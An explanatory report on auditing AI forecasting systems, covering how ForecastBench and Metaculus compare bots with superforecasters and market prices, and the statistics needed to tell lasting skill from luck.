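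How well a system compares with humans depends on which humans are included. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own plain bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3 percent. Against the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, which was below the middle.

Some researchers use the other entrants as the baseline. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), for example, subtracts the average Brier score of all the systems on each question from each system's score. This works well within one test, but the entrants change over the years. A system that always scores 0.15 would be 0.03 better than a group of entrants averaging 0.18 and 0.01 worse than a later group averaging 0.14.

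### How ForecastBench compares AI with people

ForecastBench releases a new round of yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public databases. One example was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The other half are market questions from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The leaderboard averages the scores for each type separately and gives the two averages equal weight.

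The superforecasters' scores all come from one round in July 2024, in which 39 of them took part. ForecastBench uses their median forecast on each question. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

Newer AI systems have answered different questions. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, for instance, had none in common. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty, using a formula that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out:

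Adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty by treating each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, then finding the numbers that best fit all the scores. Models that answered both old and new questions link the two sets.

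Suppose one system scores 0.10 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.05, and another scores 0.15 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.14. If the average difficulty for all questions is 0.08, their adjusted scores are 0.13 and 0.09. The second system, which answered harder questions, has the better adjusted score, although its raw score was worse.

The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus (2026) tested this on 423,396 forecasts in *The Copier Line* and found that it isn't. When the market's Brier score was 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 worse, so forecasters get better adjusted scores on questions the market priced poorly. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, because their easy and hard questions nearly balanced out. Dominus did not check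 the dataset questions, which make up the other half of the overall score. Even an imperfect adjustment helps a lot. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute called several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, after testing whether luck could explain the gaps in accuracy between the two groups. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14 to 16 percent. Such results do not prove that the AI systems are as good as superforecasters, because the test can miss a real difference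 when few questions have resolved. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first AI system to do so.

The institute cautioned that the statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and that its results were more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, thought the comparison was unfair to the superforecasters. They had worked largely alone in 2024, although controlled trials had found that teams forecast better than individuals. They had also faced many questions in little time. According to Good Judgment, each question had about eight forecasters, while even a basic client project has at least 16. Developers have since been able to study the templates behind the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters. These objections are good reasons to think superforecasters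 could beat their 2024 scores, but not to assume they would beat today's AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post complained that the benchmark is biased against AI, because it compares a single model with a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of individual members.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market price. According to the system's explanation for one meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The test covers few decisions because it starts in November 2024 and the Federal Reserve usually decides on rates only eight times a year.

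Running a new round with superforecasters would settle more than arguing further about the old one. The institute announced a new round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On November 19, Alexander still cited the July announcement as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench.

### What copying the market price would score

Entrants in ForecastBench's tournament see a market price with each market question, so a system can do well by repeating the price. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price.

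Dominus calculated the score of a system that only copied market prices. A market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price, so copying the price from the due date gives an adjusted score equal to the average difficulty. In August 2026 that average was 0.0769, which on the Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.3. But entrants see a price from ten days earlier, which is slightly less accurate, and copying it would score about 70.9. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than this on market questions. The superforecasters, who had also seen prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

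The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus calculated a median score of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The lower score is little better than that of someone who always answers 50 percent, and even the models given the price did worse than if they had just repeated it.

Dominus resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times and found that none of the 527 entries reliably beat the market price. The same corrected test found that 442 entries were less accurate than the price. Dominus describes these entries as losing to the price they were shown, which is too harsh because the test used the price on the due date. An entry that copied the older price in its prompt could be among the 442. The institute's published methodology confirms the scoring rule and the ten-day gap between the two prices, but the count is Dominus's own.

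Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the price. Dominus argues that they need no correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. Without the correction, both beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. This reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it already ranked first on market questions, and luck may have helped it reach that rank. One superforecaster raises this danger in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

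A good forecaster who reads the same news as the market will often agree with it, so a forecast close to the market price isn't proof of copying. Using the price isn't cheating, either. Cassi's system openly compares its forecast with the price and has a model reconsider any large disagreement. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this improved the system's score by nearly 0.01. But customers who can look up the price themselves need to know what the system adds to it.

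### Why the human score fell

On April 9, 2026, ForecastBench gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions. By August 10 their score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024. Their Brier score was still 0.0173 better than the market's. But ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions before it calculates the index, and that average had risen from 0.0561 to 0.0769 as more questions resolved:

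April: 100 × (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) = 80.3

August: 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6

Every entry's market score uses the same average, so the change did not put Cassi's system ahead, but it does affect claims about the size of a gap. In April, Good Judgment converted the superforecasters' 80.3 and the best AI system's 75.8 back into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50 percent larger. With August's average difficulty, the same performances would give about 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would be about a third larger. GPT-4.5's skill scores in the table above have the same weakness because they use adjusted scores.

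A skill score based on raw Brier scores for the same questions avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on other people's questions. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, which gives a skill score of 17 percent.

The superforecasters' overall score has also changed, from 0.096 in *ForecastBench*, before the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the difficulty adjustment, to 0.081 in October 2025 and 0.086 in March 2026. That month the institute adopted the Brier Index, on which 0.086 became 70.6. According to Dominus, the leaderboard's data file changed scales without changing its column names, so anyone who plotted the whole file would see a jump. The switch also moved the institute's projected date for AI to match the superforecasters from March to May 2027, because progress that is steady on one scale is not steady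 on the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute at first called the new index strictly proper, but published a correction on March 5 after a reader questioned this.

### Fresh human forecasts every season

Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a benchmark that renews its human baseline each season by having the company's professional forecasters answer some of the bots' questions. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 questions that counted, which Metaculus had drawn at random from the bot tournament. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, unlike the superforecasters in 2024, who worked alone.

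Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. It chooses those bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and *h* is the probability the professionals gave it. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did.

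| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

(The summer interval is an estimate from the published p-value of 0.935.)

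Wilson says luck can hardly explain the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but could easily explain the small change after that. The series also shows how quickly a claim about a human lead can become out of date. In July 2026 Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led every season "by a large margin". The spring results, which Wilson published on September 2, showed that the margin had almost disappeared.

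The choice of bots matters as much as the choice of people. In summer 2026 the professionals only just beat the ten best bots, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against them. In a ranking of individuals, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in spring.

### Rules for an audit that lasts for years

An auditor should recruit a human panel every year to answer the same questions as the AI systems. The panel should work in teams and update its forecasts if the systems can update theirs. Hiring superforecasters for a problem can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, as Alexander points out, so the panel may have to answer only a random sample of the questions.

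About 100 questions are enough to detect a lead as large as the one professionals had in mid-2025. If scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, the auditor needs about 800 shared questions to measure a lead to within 1.25 points. The auditor will therefore need several years of results to detect a small lead.

A new panel of human forecasters may be stronger or weaker than the last, so the auditor can keep half the members from one year to the next and also compare the panel with the market price. Suppose a system catches up with the panel in the third year. If the panel's skill score against the market fell from 15 to 5 percent that year while the system's stayed the same, the system caught up only because the panel got worse.

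To show what a system adds to the market, the auditor records the market price at the moment of each forecast and scores it like another entrant. If the question included an older price, the auditor scores that too. A system with a Brier score of 0.082 has a skill score of only about 2 percent if the price at the time scored 0.084. Questions without a market price need a separate average, with a simple rule as the baseline. A customer asking about one of its own suppliers will usually find no price, and the drop from 68.1 to 51.5 on ForecastBench suggests that a system may do much worse without one.

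The scoring rules that the auditor fixes in advance should include any constants in the formula. If the formula contains an average that changes as questions resolve, every published score needs a date. The auditor should also publish the plain difference from the baseline, such as the superforecasters' 0.0173, which does not change when other questions resolve.

An auditor who finds a better metric can adopt it, but must recalculate every earlier score and publish the old and new figures together. The auditor should also keep the superseded tables available, along with the raw Brier scores of both the system and the baseline on each question. A buyer who sees 80.3 in an old brochure and 75.6 on the current leaderboard can then tell that both scores come from the same forecasts.

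## Telling skill from luck, and whether skill lasts

Metaculus's professionals led the best bots by only 1.25 points per question in spring 2026. Whether such a lead reflects skill depends on how much the gap varies between questions, which an auditor can calculate from Metaculus's published figures. Over 99 questions, the 95 percent interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or 3.62 points either side of the average. For that many questions, such an interval extends 1.98 standard errors each way, so the standard error was 1.82 points. Multiplying by √99 gives a spread (standard deviation) of about 18 points for a single question, more than fourteen times the lead.

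### How long a record must be

To detect a true difference *d* when single questions have a spread *s*, an auditor needs about this many questions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)² ≈ 7.85 × (*s*/*d*)²

In the formula, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its power). Detecting a lead of 1.25 points takes roughly 1,700 questions. Metaculus holds its main bot tournament three times a year, so at 99 shared questions per tournament, collecting that many would take nearly six years. A test with 800 questions, enough to measure the lead to within 1.25 points, would miss a true lead of that size half the time.

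Large differences are much easier to detect. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, with a spread of about 42, and 35 questions would have been enough to detect that lead. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of five, with each group about a single event, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, each group carries only as much information as 1.7 independent questions. The auditor then needs three times as many questions, or about 5,000.

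The choice of test can also change an audit's conclusion. The professionals outscored the bots on 64 percent of the spring questions, a share that one side would reach less than 1 percent of the time if each question were a coin toss. An auditor who counted wins would therefore conclude that the professionals were better. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so an auditor who averaged the scores would find no clear difference. The average is the better measure here because large errors matter to customers, but the auditor has to choose it before seeing the results.

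### A Sharpe ratio of 3.1

FutureSearch's founder told Astral Codex Ten's author that his system was beating the stock market by 25 percent. The company's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* describes how it forecast the finances of every firm in the S&P 500 on August 5, 2025. It then built a paper portfolio, with no real money, that bet on the shares it considered most undervalued and against those it considered most overvalued, balancing the bets by industry. By May 2026 the company reported a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an abnormal return of 21 percent a year.

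Multiplying an annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years gives a t-value, which is the average return divided by its standard error. For FutureSearch's portfolio over nine months, or 0.75 years, the t-value is 3.1 × √0.75, or about 2.7. A single portfolio chosen without skill would do that well about once in 275 tries. Among 20 such portfolios, if they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 7 percent, and among 200 it is about 52 percent. FutureSearch may have tried only this one, but many other people were testing AI stock pickers at the time, and those who lost money had little reason to publish.

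All the positions also came from one round of forecasts, so the nine months tested fewer separate decisions than the number of daily returns suggests. If undervalued companies of a certain kind happened to do well, much of the portfolio would have gained together. FutureSearch argues that short-term share prices reflect psychology and momentum, and that its method works by forecasting long-term cash flows. If so, nine months of prices is a weak test of the method, whether the result is good or bad.

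Most real advisers have far lower Sharpe ratios than 3.1, and their records have to be much longer. The table shows how many years a test with 80 percent power needs:

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 1 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3.1 | 0.8 |

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, show how to correct a Sharpe ratio for the number of attempts:

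Deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(*S* − *S*₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *gS* + (*k* − 1)*S*²/4)]

*S* is the observed daily ratio, *T* is the number of days, and *S*₀ is the ratio that the best of *N* portfolios without skill would reach on average. The skewness *g* is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis *k* is above 3 when extreme days are more common than under a bell curve. Φ converts the result into a probability.

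If FutureSearch's portfolio returns followed a bell curve, the deflated ratio is 99.6 percent if the company tried one portfolio, just under 80 percent if it tried 20, and about 47 percent if it tried 200. An auditor who requires 95 percent would accept the result only if the company could show that it had tried very few portfolios. The register of entries described earlier would show how many it tried.

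### Testing many systems, every month

If an auditor assessing fifty systems demanded enough evidence from each to make even one false claim of skill unlikely, many skilled systems would fail. False discovery control instead limits the expected share of false claims among the systems the auditor calls skilled. In Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares each with the share of false claims the auditor will accept, multiplied by the p-value's rank and divided by the number of systems.

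Suppose ten systems have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.021 and 0.035, with the other five above 0.1. At an accepted rate of 5 percent, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on. The largest p-value within its limit is 0.012, so the auditor names the first three systems. Without correction, the auditor would have named five. With the strictest common correction, which holds every p-value to 0.005, the auditor would have named only one.

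Metaculus used this method to look for features that successful bots share. It tested 33 features on about 42 bots. The correction raised the p-value for a weak link between using a leading model and scoring well from 0.21 to 0.56. Metaculus treats even its stronger results mainly as ideas for further tests.

Repeated checking causes a similar problem. An auditor who tests a system without skill once at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding skill. That chance rises to about 14 percent if the auditor tests after each fifth of the record, and to about a third with monthly tests for five years. The auditor publishes results as questions resolve, and readers will look at every update, so a test valid only at the end of year five is of little use.

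Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, solve this with e-values, the numbers that also detect changes in a model's answers. The auditor starts at 1 and, after each question, multiplies by

1 + *λ* × (market's Brier score − system's Brier score)

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor sets before the outcome. If the system is never expected to beat the market, the factor averages no more than 1, and the running product has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20.

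Suppose *λ* = 1 and the system gives 75 percent to an event the market puts at 60 percent. The event happens, so the system scores 0.0625 and the market 0.16, and the product becomes 1.0975. On the next question, the system gives 20 percent and the market 30 percent. The event does not happen, which multiplies the product by 1.05. On a third question, the system gives 65 percent and the market 50 percent. The event does not happen, which multiplies the product by 0.8275 and lowers it to 0.95. Reaching 20 takes a long run of better forecasts, but the auditor may stop at any time or continue indefinitely.

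A high product shows that the system beat the market at some stage, which may have been years ago. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, by Choe and Ramdas, shows buyers how to check whether the system has been better on average. It uses a confidence sequence, which is an interval for the average difference between the system's and the market's scores so far, recalculated after every question. There is a 95 percent chance that all the intervals in the record are right. Each is wider than an ordinary interval because it has to allow for repeated checking.

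### Records that look skilled until a rare loss

None of these tests works well if the system's worst losses have not happened yet. A fund can earn steady profits by selling insurance against unlikely events, such as a market crash, and its returns will look excellent until one of those events happens.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows how easily a manager without skill can imitate one with skill. Suppose a manager holds $100 in safe government bills and each year sells a bet, which at the fund's starting size brings in $10 and pays the buyer $110 if an event with a one in eleven chance occurs. The price is fair, so the manager has no advantage. Each year, the fund has a ten in eleven chance of earning 10 percentage points more than the bills and a one in eleven chance of losing everything. The chance of five good years in a row is (10/11)⁵, or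 62 percent. During those years the extra return does not vary, so the Sharpe ratio is extremely high.

Foster and Young prove that no payment scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from such imitators. Delaying bonuses or reclaiming them after a loss does not solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's holdings. The deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't solve it either, because it estimates the frequency of large losses from the losses already in the record. A record of 60 months without such a loss is still compatible with a monthly risk of almost 5 percent.

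*Quantifying the Risk–Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) applies the Sharpe ratio and related measures to economic forecasts because two models can both beat a baseline with about the same average accuracy but have very different patterns of gains and losses.

The equivalent in probability forecasting is to call unlikely events almost impossible. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 3 percent chance of happening. An honest forecaster gives each one 3 percent, and an overconfident forecaster gives each one 0.1 percent. There is a 54 percent chance that none of the events happens. If none does, the overconfident forecaster gets an average logarithmic score of 0.001 and the honest one gets 0.030, where lower is better. Over many such sets of questions, however, the honest forecaster would do better, averaging 0.135 against 0.208.

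More questions help tell skill from luck only if their outcomes are independent. A system could answer a thousand questions about banks that would fail only in a general crisis. If a crisis has a 3 percent chance each year, there is an 86 percent chance that five years pass without one.

The auditor of a forecasting system has an advantage over a hedge fund investor because the record includes every probability, which reveals the risks the system took. The auditor can list all forecasts below 5 percent and compare the number of events that happened with the number those probabilities imply. If a system assigns a 1 percent probability to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen. Seven or more would be suspicious, because the chance of that is only 3 percent if the forecasts are right but 79 percent if the true risk is 3 percent per event. When almost no rare events have occurred,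 the auditor should tell buyers that there isn't yet enough evidence to judge how well the system forecasts them.

### What an abnormal return takes out

A record can also look like skill because its owner kept taking one kind of risk that paid off for several years. Finance researchers separate this from skill by calculating a fund's abnormal return. They usually estimate how strongly the fund's returns have moved with those of the whole market, small companies, cheap companies, and shares that have recently risen, then subtract what those exposures alone would have earned.

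Suppose a fund gains 14 percent in a year when safe bills pay 3 percent, the market returns 7 points more than bills, and small companies beat large ones by 3 points. If the fund tends to move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market, and to gain half a point for every point by which small companies beat large ones, an investor with no skill could have expected 3 + 1.2 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 12.9 percent from the same exposures. The fund beat the market's 10 percent by 4 points, but its abnormal return, the amount above that 12.9 percent, is only 1.1 points.

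A forecasting system can have similar exposures. One that leans too far toward "no" will do well in a quiet year, when few of the changes people ask about happen. Comparing the system with a baseline that answers the same questions removes some of this effect. The auditor can check for the rest by comparing the system's lead over the baseline on questions that resolved yes with its lead on those that resolved no.

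### Whether newsletters and funds keep winning

Graham and Harvey tested persistence on the newsletters in their data, which advised readers how much to keep in shares and how much in cash. They adjusted each newsletter's returns to the same variability as the stock market's and counted how often a year of beating or trailing the market led to another:

| Years in a row | Beat the market again after beating it | Trailed the market again after trailing it |
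|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 47.6% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 45.2% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 76.2% |

Newsletters that had trailed the market had about a 32 percent chance of beating it the next year, and those that had beaten it had a chance only about five percentage points higher. Longer winning streaks look better but are rare. Three good years in a row occurred 30 times, compared with 168 times for three bad years. When Graham and Harvey compared one four-year period with the next, past results strongly predicted later ones, but almost entirely because bad newsletters stayed bad. Only 3 of 46 newsletters had positive abnormal returns in two consecutive periods.

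Jaffe and Mahoney (1998) found modest persistence in the raw returns of the newsletters in Hulbert's data, but none in their abnormal returns. The newsletters tended to recommend shares that had recently done well, which may explain part of the difference. A newsletter that keeps recommending one kind of share will seem to have lasting skill for as long as that kind does well. Metrick (1999), in *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data*, studied the recommendations of 153 newsletters and found no significant skill at picking shares and no short-run persistence in abnormal returns.

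Mutual funds show much the same pattern. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), Carhart ranked US stock funds each year from 1962 to 1993 by their previous year's return. The top tenth went on to beat the bottom tenth by about 8 percentage points a year. The size and recent stock returns of the companies they held explained 4.6 points of that gap, and fees and trading costs explained another 1.7. Most of the rest came from the worst funds doing worse than those ranked just above them.

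Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, asked how many star funds luck alone would produce. They subtracted each fund's measured abnormal return to remove any skill, then drew months at random 10,000 times to see how the best and worst funds would look by luck alone. They used the same months for every fund to preserve the tendency of similar funds to rise and fall together. They found few real funds with enough skill to cover their costs. An auditor can do the same with AI systems by removing each system's lead over the baseline and redrawing whole groups of related questions.

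*U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, has the most recent figures, covering funds through the end of 2025. Of 334 large-company funds in the top half in 2021, only 4.5 percent stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25 percent expected by chance. Over three years, however, 29 percent of the top quarter stayed in the top quarter, far more than expected by chance, whereas the previous year's report found none. Funds that hold similar shares succeed and fail together, so even a table of several hundred funds may contain only a few independent results.

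Ganti and colleagues also compared 2016–2020 with 2021–2025. Only 30 percent of the top half of all domestic share funds finished in the top half again. Their comparison with the 50 percent expected by chance is too harsh, because 11 percent of the top-half funds had merged or closed and another 25 percent had changed style. Among funds that had done none of these, 47 percent of the earlier top half finished in the top half, as did 54 percent of the earlier bottom half. Among funds that hold small companies, 58 percent of the top quarter fell to the bottom quarter. Funds that hold risky company bonds were an exception, with 47 percent of the top quarter staying there, although that group had only 38 funds.

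Fund performance was no more persistent in Europe. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard* reports that 16 percent of the 408 global share funds in the top half for 2016–2020 stayed there over the next five years.

### Why skill can be real and still disappear from the returns

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, argue that a manager may be skilled even if the fund's high returns don't last. Suppose a manager's ideas are worth $5 million a year and can't be applied to more money without moving prices. In a $100 million fund, they add 5 percent to returns, and investors keep 4 percent after a 1 percent fee. Investors notice and add money until the fund reaches $500 million, when the same ideas add only 1 percent, just enough to cover the fee. The manager is as skilled as before and now earns $5 million a year, but investors earn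 nothing extra.

In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) tested whether skill lasts by measuring how much a fund beat the market in dollars rather than as a percentage. By that measure, differences in skill lasted for as long as ten years. This helps the managers' reputation, but a buyer still can't earn more by choosing last year's winner.

A forecasting company can grow without losing accuracy, because a probability does not become less accurate when more people read it. Growth can reduce the profits from betting on its forecasts, however, as the founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million acknowledged. Market prices will become more accurate as more traders use good forecasting systems, so a system's lead over the price may shrink even if its forecasts are just as accurate as before. An auditor can recognize this because the system's lead over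 a simple fixed rule stays the same.

### Forecasters who kept their lead

The strongest evidence that skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team competed in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast hundreds of political and economic events, and after each year the team named the top 2 percent superforecasters. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that forecasters' results correlated at about 0.65 from one year to the next, and that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status the following year.

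Some of that persistence may have come from the project putting its winners in teams with other top forecasters, where they shared research and criticized one another's reasoning. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that only about a quarter of the top 2 percent stayed there, so the teams probably contributed a good deal to the 70 percent. The project also compared forecasters mainly with other volunteers, who are easier to beat than the professionals in a stock market.

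AI systems have had little time to show that their skill lasts, but some results look promising. By early July 2026, two of the ten best humans in the spring Metaculus Cup were in the top ten of the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. So were two AI systems that had reached the top ten in spring, Laertes and Mantic's. On August 20, Laertes was leading and benshindel, one of those two humans, was second, according to de Neufville. Laertes finished first in the whole field with 1,099 points, according to standings FutureSearch published in November. Mantic's system also finished ahead of every human.

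It is hard to judge whether two of ten humans returning to the top ten shows skill, because that depends on who counts as a competitor. If all of the more than 600 people who entered in summer had an equal chance, an average of only 0.17 of the ten would return by luck. But many entrants answer just a few questions. If only about 54 regulars are really competing, the number who answered most questions in spring, about 1.9 would return by luck.

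FutureSearch's results in a series of two-week Metaculus contests are more informative because there are more of them. From June through October 2026 its bot finished 2nd, 1st, 1st, 2nd, 6th, 10th, 4th, 1st, 5th, 7th and 17th, while the number of entrants grew from 111 to 407. The contests follow one another without a gap, so the company has not left out a bad one. The bot finished in the top 6 percent every time, which luck can't explain. Yet nine different bots won the 11 contests. A buyer could have predicted from the early results that FutureSearch would do well but not which bot would come first.

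On questions like those in past tournaments, a good AI system will probably stay ahead of weak competitors, as the best volunteers did in Tetlock's project, because it runs the same program every time and its effort doesn't decline. Its lead over other top systems will be less secure, since rivals can rent the same models and its maker may replace the version that earned the record. Its lead over market prices should behave more like a fund's abnormal return.

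An auditor can estimate how much of a system's lead will last into next year. Suppose the auditor splits one year's questions at random and finds that systems' scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.67. The standard correction for using only half the questions, 2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67), gives 0.80 for the full year, so about a fifth of the variation in scores comes from luck. If the correlation between one year's scores and the next is 0.5, skill must have changed, because luck alone would have lowered it only to 0.80. Dividing 0.5 by 0.80 gives a correlation of about 0.63 between true skill in the two years. The 0.5 is the useful number for a buyer, because it implies that a system that beat the average by 0.020 this year should beat it by about 0.010 next year.

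### Whether skill carries over to a new subject

Tetlock's superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on politics and economics, and their forecasts of AI progress have been much worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

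Knowing the subject did not guarantee an accurate forecast either. Todd, who writes about AI for a living, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 percent by September. These errors are less independent than they look. Nearly all of them came from expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did, and a forecaster who got that one trend wrong would have missed on a dozen questions.

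Even within AI, accuracy varied with the kind of question. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI. Their median forecasts were close on several technical tests. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. But they expected the leading companies' annualized revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters had much less past data on AI's effects than on its test scores.

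*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar divide in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts. In 2021 he published a detailed description of what AI would look like by 2026. He correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents that write notes to themselves, but wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Later forecasts by his team were roughly right about technology but wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories' efforts by mid-2026. Nardo argues that extending a steady trend works for technology but not for politics. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few famous predictions that readers graded afterward, without probabilities or a baseline.

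These reviews concern people, and a broadly trained AI system might transfer its skill to new subjects more easily. But when Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI systems for the chance of an American–Chinese treaty to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centers, they gave 1 and 2.2 percent. He hopes for such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably too different from those the systems had been shown to forecast well. He may be right, but anyone can use that argument to dismiss an unwelcome forecast, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding which questions a track record covers that doesn't depend on the forecast.

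One such rule combines a system's results on a subject with its results on all others. Suppose a system beats its baseline by 0.030 Brier points overall but trails by 0.010 on 25 questions about wars. If the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.25, the war result has a standard error of 0.050 and is nearly useless by itself. If true leads typically vary between subjects by 0.020, the war result should get a weight of 0.020² / (0.020² + 0.050²), or about 14 percent. The best estimate for wars is then a lead of about 0.024.

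With no war questions, the estimate would be the overall lead of 0.030, give or take 0.020. That holds only if wars differ from the tested subjects about as much as those subjects differ from one another. The auditor can test the rule by leaving out one subject at a time, predicting the system's lead on that subject from its results on the others, and checking how far off the prediction was.

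## Forecasts that take years to resolve

In July 2026, FutureSearch's AI system gave a 7 percent chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. A donor deciding whether to fund research on respiratory infections needs this kind of forecast. But it may be impossible to score these forecasts until 2040, and by then both companies will almost certainly have retired the versions of their systems that made them.

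The three forecasts are close together, but forecasters who read the same articles often agree even when they are wrong. FutureSearch's system based its answer partly on fifty years of failed work on cold vaccines, and anyone else who looked up the subject would find the same history. Its explanation also described halving colds in fourteen years as extremely hard unless AI greatly accelerated the work. If all three forecasters underestimated how much AI will speed up medicine, their forecasts are all too low.

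Whole groups of experts can make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

The outcome in 2040 won't be strong evidence by itself either, because colds probably won't halve even if the true chance of halving is 25 percent.

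### Why early results favor forecasters who say yes

A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only if it happens. Otherwise it stays open until the deadline. An auditor who scores only the resolved questions before then will see only events that happened, and will favor forecasters who say yes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that this bias makes even a perfect forecaster look too cautious. Questions about whether something will last until 2040 have the opposite bias, because they can resolve early only as no.

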